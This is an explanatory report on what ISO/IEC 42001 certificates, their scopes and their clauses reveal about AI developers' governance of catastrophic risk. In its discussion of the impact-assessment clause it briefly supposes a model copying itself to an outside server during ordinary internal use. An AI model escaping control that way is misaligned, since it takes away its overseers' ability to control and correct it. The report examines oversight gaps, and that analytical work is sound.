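# What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows about a developer's catastrophic risk governance

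## What the certificate is and what catastrophic risk governance involves

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is an outside auditing company's statement that an organization manages its artificial intelligence (AI) work as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes. Several large AI developers hold one. People who are shown a developer's certificate need to work out what they can conclude from it about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that the developer's AI contributes to mass harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside human control.

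At a minimum, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that the developer has an organized way of managing AI and that an outside auditor checked it against a published list of requirements. Readers reasonably disagree about how much assurance this provides. Some consider it meaningful because an independent auditor had to look inside the company before issuing the certificate, while others treat it as paperwork because a company can keep immaculate records of a poor process. How much the certificate shows about catastrophic risk depends on what the requirements cover and how closely the auditor looked.

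### Management systems and their shared clauses

The certificate covers a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organization uses to set and pursue objectives. A restaurant kitchen has a small one for food safety. The owner decides how cold the fridge must be, a cook logs its temperature twice a day, and the owner checks the log every Monday and calls a repairman if the temperature has been rising. An AI management system (AIMS) is a management system for providing, developing or using AI systems. It belongs to the organization, so a certificate for it is not an evaluation of any particular model.

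The kitchen also follows the plan-do-check-act cycle, which is central to ISO's management-system standards. The owner plans the temperature and the routine, the cook carries out the routine, and the owner checks the log and acts on it by fixing the fridge or changing the routine. Then the cycle starts again. In theory, an organization that keeps repeating this cycle will get better at whatever it has set out to do.

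ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes such standards on many subjects, including quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). It publishes some of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The older standards all had different structures, which confused companies trying to implement them, according to the *Introducing Annex SL Whitepaper* from BSI, the British standards organization. ISO responded with Annex SL, part of its rules for the committees that write standards. Under the 2021 text (ISO/IEC, 2021), every committee that writes requirements for a management system must use the same clause numbers in the same order, with the same titles, core text and basic definitions. This shared format is called the Harmonized Structure. A committee may add material on its own subject if it does not contradict or undermine the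 shared text. The format mainly helps companies that want one "integrated" system to satisfy several standards at once.

The name is still in common use but is going out of date. In a letter titled *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, ISO director Rossi (2026) announced a merged rulebook that would take effect on 5 October 2026. That edition, ISO/IEC (2026), has the rules for management-system standards in Annex Q.

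Clauses 1 to 3 of each standard give its scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and are the ones that matter for certification, according to *Definition of High Level Structure*, an explainer from the certification company DQS. The match with the plan-do-check-act cycle in the last column is approximate.

| Clause | Title | What the organization has to do | Stage |
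|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organization | Work out what affects its aims, who has a stake in them, and where the system's boundary runs | Plan |
| 5 | Leadership | Have top management set a policy and hand out responsibilities | Plan |
| 6 | Planning | Decide which risks to address and how, and set objectives | Plan |
| 7 | Support | Provide resources, competent people and controlled documents | Do |
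| 8 | Operation | Carry out what it planned | Do |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and report to top management | Check |
| 10 | Improvement | Correct failures, remove their causes and keep improving | Act |

ISO management system standards share a common structure, so much of what an auditor checks under ISO/IEC 42001 would be familiar to an auditor of a furniture factory, such as whether the company controls its documents, conducts internal audits and has top management review the results. A developer that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has many of these processes in place before it turns to AI. Part of what the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows is therefore that a company is orderly in general, though orderly companies probably do handle risk better than chaotic ones.

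The 2021 text of Annex SL also bars committees from putting product specifications, test methods or "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for an organization's products and services into a management-system standard. The 2026 text keeps the ban. On a plain reading, the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 could not have required that a model scoring above a given level on a biological-weapons test stay unreleased. Such limits have to come from the developer or from the law. A developer may set limits as strict as it likes and apply them through its management system, which gives the auditor something substantive to examine.

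### ISO/IEC 42001 in outline

The first edition of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) was published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a practitioner's comparison of the standard with American guidance and European law, describes it as the first international standard to specify requirements for an AI management system (AIMS). National and regional bodies republish it under their own labels, sometimes with a later year. The Slovenian edition (SIST, 2026) is named EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 but contains the 2023 standard. The Indian edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), is identical to the international text.

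The standard applies to organizations of any size or type that provide or use products or services that use AI. A company that trains the world's most capable models and an insurer that has bought a chatbot can both seek certification to the same standard.

The main additions for AI are in Clauses 6 and 8. Under Clause 6, the organization designs processes for assessing AI risks, treating them (deciding what to do about each one), and assessing the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and societies. Under Clause 8, it carries out these processes and keeps the results.

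Annex A then provides 38 controls to choose from. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and the definition includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The controls fall into nine groups. The largest has nine controls and covers an AI system's life cycle, from design to deployment and monitoring. Resources and data have five each, and impact assessment and information for outsiders have four each. Policy, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers have three each. Internal organization has two, one of which is a process for reporting concerns about the organization's role with an AI system. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice, Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D discusses use in different sectors.

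An organization does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It assesses its risks, chooses how to treat them, and works out which controls the treatment needs. It then checks its list against Annex A for any necessary controls it has missed, and adds its own where Annex A falls short. The statement of applicability (SoA) lists the necessary controls and explains why controls were included or excluded. The designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

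So two developers with the same certificate may run quite different controls. One might have added controls against model theft or the use of its models in weapons work, while the other has stayed close to Annex A. The Statement of Applicability (SoA) is therefore likely to be more informative than the certificate about how a developer handles catastrophic risk.

### Who vouches for whom

ISO and IEC write the standard. ISO does not certify anyone against it or approve the companies that do, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. The phrase "ISO-certified" misleads many people about this. Certification bodies, mostly private companies, audit the developer and issue the certificate under their own name and logo. They are responsible for the certificate, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*.

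Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, check certification bodies and approve them for particular kinds of work. An accreditation body vouches for the certifier's competence and impartiality but does not itself certify the developer. Accreditation bodies belong to an international organization, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which has taken over the roles of the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, as ISO notes.

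Each level needs criteria for judging the level below, and two main documents set them for certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify any kind of management system, such as quality or security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements it with requirements for bodies that certify AIMSs (ISO, 2025). These requirements cover conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the calculation of audit time, and the contents of the certificate (ISO/IEC, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess certifiers. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so for about nineteen months certifiers could audit AIMSs but had no published AI-specific supplement.

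ISO/IEC 42006 also classes this kind of certification as a third-party assessment, meaning that the assessor is neither the developer nor its customer. A developer's audit of itself is first-party, and a customer's audit of its supplier is second-party. ISO and IEC also separate management system certification from product certification, which has its own general standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A product certification scheme may use an AIMS certificate to avoid duplicate testing, but the AIMS certificate alone does not certify the product.

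ISO says that ISO/IEC 42006 gives customers confidence that certified organizations "meet the expectations set out in ISO/IEC 42001". That aim is sensible, and certifiers have a reason to take the work seriously because they risk losing their accreditation. But even if every body in the accreditation and certification chain were honest and competent, the certificate would reliably show only whether the developer does what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, not how it handles matters the standard doesn't cover.

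### Seven questions about catastrophic risk governance

Catastrophic risk governance is how a developer identifies, limits and makes decisions about risks of mass harm from its AI. It includes deciding who can stop a project. Some developers publish their own policy, called a frontier safety framework, which sets out dangerous capabilities, thresholds for them and the safeguards that apply when a threshold is reached. Others may govern the same risks through internal rules that outsiders don't see. This report uses seven working questions to compare these two approaches with each other and a certificate with either. The questions don't come from any standard or statute, and another analyst might divide the subject differently.

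1. Does the developer name the dangerous capabilities it is looking for? A general commitment to safety gives nobody anything to test. "Gives a novice real help in producing a pathogen" does.
2. Does it set thresholds and justify them? A threshold is the level of capability at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, must follow. Without a stated reason for the level, an outsider cannot tell a considered line from one that the developer drew just above its next model.
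3. Do tests run before the decisions that depend on them? A careful evaluation that arrives a week after release may help with the next model, but it had no influence on this one.
4. Who approves release, and who approves internal use? Internal use needs an answer of its own, because a developer's staff may give a new model access to code and computers well before any customer touches it.
5. Does the developer secure the model weights? The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
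6. Does it act on incidents? Logging an incident is the easy part. The harder part is changing a safeguard, a threshold or a launch date because of it.
7. Can someone stop the work? This asks for a named person or body with the authority to halt training or deployment when a halt is expensive, and for some sign that they would use it.

An auditor could read documents and interview staff to settle parts of these questions, such as whether a threshold exists or whether an approval is signed and dated. Other parts require a judgement about the danger itself, and even specialists may disagree about whether a threshold is low enough or a test hard enough.

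### Conformity and adequacy

Two words mark this difference. Conformity, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text as in the original, is the fulfilment of a requirement, and a nonconformity is a failure to fulfil one. Adequacy is whether a process or safeguard, even if people follow it perfectly, is good enough for the risk it addresses. (The standard also uses the word "adequacy", in Clause 9, for something that top management reviews in its own management system. That is a duty on the managers, and an outside finding that a safeguard suffices would be another matter.)

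Suppose the owner of the restaurant has set the fridge at 12 degrees Celsius, which is too warm for raw chicken. The cook reads the thermometer on time, the log is complete, and the Monday review always takes place. An auditor who compares the practice with the owner's rule will find full conformity, but the chicken will still spoil. At another restaurant, the owner has set the limit at 4 degrees and the cook forgets the log twice a week. That kitchen has a nonconformity on its record, although its food is probably safer.

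A developer could be certified with a risk threshold that is too high, if management has documented and approved the threshold and reviews it every year. Dhiman similarly reads ISO/IEC 42001 as governing an organization's processes and leaving the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. This conclusion comes from comparing documents, so it does not show how thorough auditors are in practice.

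Even the most effective management system cannot realistically guarantee full conformity with every requirement at any given moment, according to the guidance for committees that use the Harmonized Structure (translated into Japanese by ISO/TMB/TAG対応国内委員会 as *MSSのための調和させる構造，及びその利用に関する手引*, 2026). A certified developer can therefore have a lapse even if its certificate is honest.

Still, conformity and adequacy are connected. Without a log, nobody in either kitchen would know that a fridge had failed, and an owner who reads the log every Monday and hears about sick customers may decide to set the fridge colder. This seems the best general argument for management systems. They make an organization more likely to notice that a limit is wrong, even though they do not supply the right one. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risk than for food. A restaurant can learn from a few upset stomachs,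 but a developer cannot wait for a mass-casualty event to discover that its threshold was too high. It has to learn from tests, near misses and outside criticism, so the value of its management system here depends on whether that information reaches the people who set the threshold.

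## Reading the certificate: issuer, scope and dates

A management system can help a warning reach the people who set a threshold from the staff who noticed the problem only if it covers both groups. The certificate shows what the system covers in a scope statement, a few names and some dates. A reader who has seen only the company's announcement may have missed the most important lines of this short document.

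### The fields on the document

Under Clause 8.2.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, a certificate must carry a unique code and identify the client and its location, the standard the client was certified against, the scope, the certifier, the date the certificate takes effect, and the date it expires or comes up for recertification. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces the clause in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

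A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is a public example of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier A-LIGN issued it to Automation Anywhere, which sells automation software with AI features. Automation Anywhere is not a frontier developer, but a frontier developer's certificate needs the same fields.

A reader should check the certifier first, because everything else on the certificate depends on who issued it. An accreditation body should have approved the certifier for AI management systems in particular. Approval for information security isn't enough. NABCB, for instance, has a form only for certifiers seeking approval in the AI field. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows but does not require an accreditation symbol on the certificate, so a certifier may be accredited even if the symbol is missing. The accreditation body can confirm whether it is.

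The next field names the certified organization, here "Automation Anywhere, Inc." at an address in San Jose. Large companies consist of many legal entities, and the certificate may name a different one from the one a reader has in mind. Oracle, for example, announced its certification in the name of Oracle America, Inc. A developer could train its models in one company and sell access to them through another.

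A-LIGN's certificate also lists the departments at the San Jose site in two groups. Development, data science and cloud security are "Inclusions", while senior management, legal and procurement are among the "Restricted Inclusions". The certificate doesn't explain the restriction. The auditors may simply have examined those departments only as far as they support the AI management system, which would be reasonable. If a frontier developer's certificate put "Senior Management" under the same label, a reader would have good reason to ask what it meant, because senior managers are usually the people who can stop a launch.

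The scope statement is the longest field. Automation Anywhere's covers the AI-based products, platforms and solutions that the company delivers to customers, including "custom homegrown models" and language models from outside suppliers. It also lists the cloud environments that host them, the teams that design, test, deploy and support them, and the company's roles as "AI Provider and AI User". An internal tool that is never delivered to customers seems to fall outside the wording about delivery, but the "AI User" role might cover it, so an outsider would have to ask whether it is in scope.

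The certificate next lists the SoA version, here version 1.2 of 4 June 2025, which is about four and a half months older than the certificate. It gives the version number and date but not the controls themselves. The number is still useful. For example, a developer might show a customer version 2.0 of its SoA, with new controls against weapons misuse, while the certificate lists version 1.2. The certificate was not based on those new controls, so the customer should ask whether the certifier has examined them since.

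A-LIGN made its certification decision on 21 October 2025, and the certificate expires on 21 October 2028. This is the usual three-year cycle, with surveillance audits in between. A company can display an early "original certification date" even if its certification later lapsed for a time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets the certifier keep that date on the certificate as long as it also shows the dates of the current cycle, the expiry date of the previous cycle and the date of the recertification audit.

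Under Clause 8.2.2 of ISO/IEC 42006, an authorized person must also sign the certificate, which must give the SoA version and state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. A developer therefore cannot properly use the certificate to label a model "ISO/IEC 42001 certified". A-LIGN's certificate cites only ISO/IEC 17021-1 (misprinted as "170201-1"), but it gives the SoA version, names the executive who authorized it, and states that it does not certify the company's products, processes or services.

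Some certifiers disclaim more than this. EY CertifyPoint states in the *Certificate* it issued to Google for a quality management system that its assessments rely on samples, so nobody should read the certificate as a promise about how well Google performs. That certificate covers ISO 9001, not ISO/IEC 42001, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs both kinds of audit.

### Confirming that the certificate is current

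A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate while old copies remain online, so a reader should check its status. Clause 8.1.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to tell anyone who asks the status of a given certification and, for a named client, the standard, the scope, and the city and country. An email quoting the certificate number should be enough. In exceptional cases, such as for security reasons, the client can ask the certifier to limit access to some of this information. If a certifier declines to confirm the scope of a frontier developer's certificate, the reader should ask whether the client requested this and why.

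The certifier will not usually disclose more, because Clause 8.4.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the client's written consent before the certifier gives a third party other information about the client, except where the standard requires disclosure. The Statement of Applicability (SoA) and the audit report therefore have to come from the developer.

Public databases are a second source. Google's ISO/IEC 42001 page refers readers to IAF CertSearch, an online database of accredited certificates, for the Google Cloud certificate. Other registries may hold less information. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry for the developer of the Claude models, but the entry shows no scope. It is dated 21 October 2025, but Anthropic (2025) announced the certification on 13 January 2025, so the registry's date is at least nine months later than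 the date of certification.

### How a scope statement narrows a claim

ServiceNow, which sells business workflow software, announced that its certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards and requirements". But a footnote limits the scope to the management system "supporting ServiceNow AI", in two named roles and under version 1.0 of the Statement of Applicability (SoA), dated 22 August 2025.

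The footnote substantially limits the claim. The certificate covers a management system and does not validate the AI's capabilities. "ServiceNow AI" is a family of product features, which the footnote describes as agents, tools and utilities that use both ServiceNow's own models and other companies' models. An AI project elsewhere in the company would fall outside it. A ServiceNow customer could not tell from this how much of the training of ServiceNow's own models is in scope. The other companies are presumably responsible for governing the training of their models.

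The two roles are "AI producer" and "AI provider". Roughly, a producer builds AI systems, a provider offers them to others, and a customer or user uses them. One organization can have several roles, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier's audit programme to identify them. ServiceNow's footnote doesn't list the user role, so if the company's recruiters sorted job applications with a chatbot bought from another company, that use would probably be outside the scope.

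ServiceNow at least printed the footnote, but the large model developers' web pages on their certificates, which the next part draws on, give neither the roles nor the version of the Statement of Applicability (SoA).

### What the large developers have certified

Those pages may describe the scope more loosely than the certificates do, so the table is a starting point for reading the certificates. Anthropic has put its certificate in its Trust Center. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* directs readers to the company's Service Trust Portal for the certificate and the audit report, which is more than most outsiders get to see. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), refers readers to the certificate for the list of covered services. Patil's post *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* lists the four services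 AWS first announced. Manfra (2024) announced Google's certification in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, and Gauthier and Leist announced IBM's in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

| Developer | Date announced | Certifier | Scope, as the company describes it | What the description does not mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
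| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | Schellman | "our AI management system"; a support page lists the certificate under commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Any list of teams or sites; the support page deals with consumer plans separately |
| OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI's compliance pages list other certificates but not this one | Not applicable |
| Microsoft | No date on the overview | Not named | "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat"; a separate announcement adds Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | The training of Microsoft's own models or of those it obtains from OpenAI |
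| AWS | November 2024 | Schellman | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe | The training of Amazon's own models |
| Google | 18 December 2024 | Not named | "Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, and Gemini (App)" | Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models |
| IBM | No date on the announcement | Schellman | The AI management system of the "IBM Granite open-source language models" | IBM's other AI work |

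The support page in Anthropic's row lists the credentials for the company's commercial products and refers users of its consumer plans to another article. This suggests that the certificate covers the commercial products, but only the certificate's wording would confirm whether consumer products are excluded.

Whether OpenAI holds a certificate is harder to establish because two outside lists disagree. StackPosture's *OpenAI* marks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as verified against OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June 2026. EFROS's *OpenAI ChatGPT*, also citing the portal, lists none as of May 2026. They could both be right if OpenAI received the certificate between those dates. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, has columns for ISO/IEC 27001 (security) and ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy) and none for ISO/IEC 42001.

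That missing column is weak evidence, since the same page also omits ISO 27017 and 27018, which OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists among the company's certifications. The portal's summary of certifications doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001 either. According to its change log, StackPosture once linked OpenAI's entry to a page belonging to another company, Datadog. OpenAI may still hold a certificate, but the claim is unconfirmed until the company supplies a certificate number or names a certifier.

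A customer may also use OpenAI's models through a service that another company has had certified. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports that the Azure service includes OpenAI's models. The certificate belongs to Microsoft and is evidence about how Microsoft manages the service, not about how OpenAI trained those models or tested them for dangerous capabilities. AWS makes a related point when it tells its customers that they do not become certified "by association" when they build on a certified service.

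The table leaves out Meta, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers, but their absence is not evidence that they lack a certificate. To check, a reader can ask the company for a certificate number, confirm it with the certifier and search IAF CertSearch under the full legal name of the company or a subsidiary.

### Whether the scope reaches catastrophic risk

The work that matters most for catastrophic risk is training models, testing them for dangerous capabilities, using them internally before release, and protecting their weights. None of the public scope descriptions in the table mentions the last three. IBM's comes closest to mentioning training, because it centers on a family of models.

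A certificate's scope can leave an activity unmentioned without excluding it. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March. Its engineers start using the model to write code in April, a team tests whether it can help with biological weapons in May, and customers get access through the API in June. The developer's certificate covers "the API". On the narrowest reading, the management system covers the model only from June, while a wider reading includes all the work that produced the service.

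The wider reading fits the standard better, because Annex A contains controls for an AI system's whole life cycle, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks. But a list of products does not show which reading the developer and its certifier adopted. A scope statement can be more explicit, as in Automation Anywhere's certificate, which refers to design, development and testing as well as the finished products.

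Even on the wider reading, the scope could leave out some of the work. Internal use is probably the easiest to miss. A list of products describes what customers receive, so it may not cover an engineer giving an unreleased model access to the company's code. A developer might also abandon a model after months of internal use, before it becomes part of any listed product. The roles on the certificate or in the SoA may help. If the developer appears only as a producer and provider, a reader should ask whether the certificate covers its own staff's use of AI.

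The general controls for checking an AI system before release could cover dangerous-capability testing, but the scope statement won't show which tests the developer runs. To find that out, a reader would need the Statement of Applicability (SoA) or, better, the test plans.

The security of model weights may fall mainly under a different certificate, ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. Anthropic lists one beside its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and OpenAI's covers its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu services. These certificates raise the same problem of scope, because a developer may keep one copy of the weights on the servers that answer customers and another on the machines where researchers work. Either copy would give a thief the weights, so a reader concerned about theft should check whether the security certificate's scope includes both places.

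Developers can have sensible reasons for limiting a certificate to commercial products. Customers ask for certificates that cover what they are buying. A narrow scope is also easier to audit well, and a company can start with one product and extend the scope later, as Microsoft seems to have done. However, even a careful audit of an office chatbot may leave out the part of the company where catastrophic risks first appear.

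### What a company may say about its certificate

Under Clause 8.3.4 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier must bind the client by contract not to make misleading statements about its certification. The client may not imply that the certifier has certified a product, service or process, or that the certificate covers activities or sites outside its scope. If the certifier narrows the scope, the client must amend its advertising. Clause 8.3.5 requires the certifier to act on misuse, and its options include requesting a correction, withdrawing the certificate and taking legal action. An outsider who thinks a claim is misleading can complain to the certifier, which must publish its process for handling complaints.

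Anthropic's announcement is a good test of these rules because it is fairly careful but not especially restrained. It describes the certificate as "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating potential risks from its AI systems.

That sentence is defensible. The audit was independent, and the announcement names Schellman and the body that accredited it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires processes for assessing and treating AI risks, and "comprehensive" can reasonably describe a system that runs from policy to correction. Anthropic also says that the certificate is for its management system and tells readers where to find the document. It mentions its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, as existing work that the certification "builds on", but does not claim that Schellman judged the policy's thresholds.

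One objection to the sentence is that it could mislead newcomers. "Our AI systems" sounds like all of them, and Anthropic doesn't mention in the announcement that a certificate has a scope. "Comprehensive" can suggest that the framework deals adequately with every serious risk, which a conformity audit does not establish. Anthropic also lists "rigorous testing" as a key element of the framework, but specialists would have to judge whether a test for, say, biological weapons is rigorous. And because Anthropic is well known for its concern with catastrophic risk, some readers will assume that the auditors examined that risk.

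Whether the wording goes too far under Clause 8.3.4 depends mostly on the certificate's scope. If the scope covers all of Anthropic's AI systems, the sentence is ordinary promotional language, but if it covers only commercial services, "our AI systems" claims more than the certificate supports. In either case, a cautious reader can say instead that an accredited certifier found that Anthropic's AI management system conformed to ISO/IEC 42001 within the certified scope.

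Other companies come closer to claiming that a product is certified. Google Cloud has a table that marks the product Gemini for Google Cloud "Yes" for compliance with ISO 42001. Gauthier and Leist correctly describe IBM's certificate as covering the management system of the Granite models, but they also quote an IBM vice president calling Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar". TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* goes further and reports that the Granite 4.0 models "are ISO 42001 certified". Clause 8.3.4 does not bind journalists, because they have no contract with the certifier, but their readers are still misinformed.

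The rule against calling a model certified exists because a buyer who reads that claim will naturally suppose that somebody tested the model. A company could see the claim as harmless shorthand, which is understandable because its scope statement lists products, buyers ask about products, and a procurement form may offer only a box to tick. Advertising a clean audit can mislead in a similar way. IBM reports no nonconformities, and AWS reports no findings at its first surveillance audit. These are good results, but they concern only conformity within the certificate's scope.

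### Certificates that came before ISO/IEC 42006

AWS, Google and Anthropic announced their certificates between November 2024 and January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025. Their certifiers could have consulted at most a draft of that standard, and the published rules they had to follow were in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

Those rules cover conflicts of interest, the two-stage audit and the certification decision. They also require the certifier to define what its auditors need to know, but they largely let the certifier decide what that knowledge is and how to work out the length of an audit. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum requirements. For example, each auditor needs at least one year of practical experience related to AI, and an annex governs the calculation of audit time.

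An early certifier may have voluntarily met or exceeded all of the later minimum requirements. According to Gauthier and Leist, the American accreditation body ANAB recognized its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, Schellman, in 2024, so Schellman's work at least had outside oversight. Still, someone relying on an early certificate cannot assume that its auditors met the later minimum, and should ask the certifier what experience they had with AI.

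Later audits may have closed the gap. AWS had its first surveillance audit in November 2025, four months after ISO/IEC 42006 was published, though Patil does not mention which criteria the auditors used. On the usual three-year cycle, the earliest of these certificates are due for renewal in late 2027 and early 2028.

The only transition rule in ISO/IEC 42006 is in Clause 7.2.2.3 and concerns audit team leaders. A team leader normally needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information-security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, which on a plain reading means until the end of 2027. An audit under the new standard could therefore still have a leader whose qualifying experience comes from information security. The rule sets no date by which certifiers must meet the rest of ISO/IEC 42006. Anyone who needs that date can ask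 the accreditation body, which for Schellman is ANAB, and can ask the certifier whether it has already made the change.

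## Checking what the standard requires about risk

If a developer's certificate is current, comes from an accredited certifier and covers the teams that train and test its models, the text of ISO/IEC 42001 determines what the developer had to do about catastrophic risk to earn it. Neither the requirements in Clauses 4 to 10 nor the controls in Annex A mention biological weapons, mass casualties or the loss of human control. The only global problem Clause 4 names is climate change, which every organization must consider as a possible relevant issue. Any requirement to address catastrophic risk must therefore come from more general terms, such as "societies" and "foreseeable misuse".

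A reader can check the standard's wording in two places. The published preview of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) includes the clause titles, the introduction and the first definitions, but stops before Clause 4. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the requirements, and its clause titles and introduction match the preview.

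### The clauses where catastrophic risk could enter

| Clause | What must exist | What the developer must do | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 4.3, context and scope | A documented scope | Work out which issues and outside parties matter, and which of those parties' requirements the system will address | The developer, though the certifier checks the scope |
| 6.1.1, risk criteria | Criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Set the criteria and maintain them | The developer |
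| 6.1.2, risk assessment | A documented process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results | Assess consequences and, where applicable, likelihood, then compare the results with the criteria | The developer, by its own criteria |
| 6.1.3, risk treatment | A treatment plan and a statement of applicability (SoA) | Choose controls, and get approval for the plan and the remaining risk | Managers whom the developer designates |
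| 6.1.4, AI system impact assessment | A process and documented results | Determine what deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and societies | The developer, within the meaning of "foreseeable" |
| 8.1 to 8.4, operation | Records of assessments and treatments | Carry out the plans, repeat the assessments and verify that the treatment works | The developer, which sets the intervals and decides which changes are significant |
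| 9.3, management review | Records of the results | Review whether the system is still suitable, adequate and effective | Top management |

Clause 6.1.1 probably matters most for catastrophic risk. It requires criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and a threshold in a frontier safety framework could serve as one of them. But the clause doesn't supply a threshold. A note refers organizations to two other ISO/IEC documents for help in deciding how much risk to take.

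The scope set under Clause 4 also affects who counts as top management. If the management system covers only part of an organization, the standard defines "top management" as the people who run that part. When a developer has certified only its API business, the managers who review the system could be the heads of that business, and they may have no power to stop a training run.

Clause 6.1.2 requires the developer to identify risks that help or hinder it in achieving its AI objectives, which it writes itself. If those objectives concern accuracy, uptime and customer satisfaction, a terrorist's use of the model would hinder them only indirectly. The developer must also assess the consequences for individuals and societies, but only for risks it has already identified.

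The impact assessment in Clause 6.1.4 fills much of this gap because it starts from the people an AI system could affect. It must cover foreseeable misuse, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* also notes, and the developer must then consider the results in its risk assessment. Using an AI system to help make a biological weapon is plainly misuse, and a frontier developer would find it hard to argue today that this was unforeseeable.

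Loss of control doesn't fit the wording as well. If a model copies itself to an outside server while an engineer is using it for ordinary programming, nobody has misused it. The developer would have to treat the escape as a possible consequence of the intended use, or as one of the "predictable failures" that Annex B suggests documenting. Internal use before release also fits poorly. The process in Clause 6.1.4 must cover the consequences of developing AI systems, but the clause's next sentence refers to a system's "deployment". A developer could claim that it has not yet deployed a model that only its own staff can use.

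The guidance in Annex B could also draw a developer's attention away from catastrophic risk. Its examples of societal impact include access to loans, election misinformation, criminal justice, medical diagnosis and greenhouse gas emissions. National security is listed among government matters but not explained. A team could work through every example and write a long assessment without mentioning pathogens. However, the guidance also covers how others could misuse an organization's systems to harm society, which gives a team that thinks beyond the examples a reason to include pathogens.

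Under Clause 8, the developer repeats the risk assessment and the impact assessment at planned intervals or when there are significant changes. The developer may do the risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but the wording for the impact assessment mentions only proposed changes. A developer that assessed a new model's risks a few days after releasing it might therefore satisfy the risk assessment wording but would have trouble with the impact assessment wording. An auditor who cares whether dangerous-capability tests come before the launch decision should probably rely on the impact assessment wording.

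Clause 9.3 requires top management's review to cover changes in the organization's circumstances and trends in nonconformities, monitoring results and audit results. The list of required inputs doesn't include the results of the risk assessment or the impact assessment. A developer can add them, and "monitoring and measurement results" could include scores from a dangerous-capability test. But if the managers saw only charts of overdue corrective actions, an auditor who objected would have to rely on the general duty to review the management system's adequacy.

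If a law forbade the release of models above some level of capability, the developer could not replace that level with its own, because Clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. However, ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

### The controls in Annex A

Several of the 38 controls bear on catastrophic risk, and a frontier developer would struggle to justify excluding them in its SoA.

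Control A.5.5 requires a developer to assess and document the potential societal impacts of its AI systems throughout their life cycle, including while a model is in training and once it is in use. The developer still decides how deep the assessment goes.

The control on testing, A.6.2.4, requires the developer to define and document "verification and validation measures" and the criteria for using them. The developer chooses the tests and the pass marks. Annex B advises it to plan how it will evaluate the system for risks to people and societies, to set acceptable error rates, and to evaluate the system against the criteria it has documented. If the system fails, Annex B advises the developer to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" but doesn't call for a halt, so the developer could still release the system with extra safeguards, a narrower intended use or a revised performance requirement.

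Under A.6.2.5, the developer writes a deployment plan and makes sure the "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. The guidance suggests release criteria, which can include tests the system must pass and management approvals. This control is the closest the standard comes to requiring someone to sign off on a dangerous model before release. A developer could put its whole frontier safety framework under this control, and an auditor could then ask to see the test result, the signature and their dates.

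A.6.2.6 covers monitoring after release. Its stated minimum is system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support, which mostly concern whether the product works. A developer that also looks for users trying to make weapons does more than this minimum.

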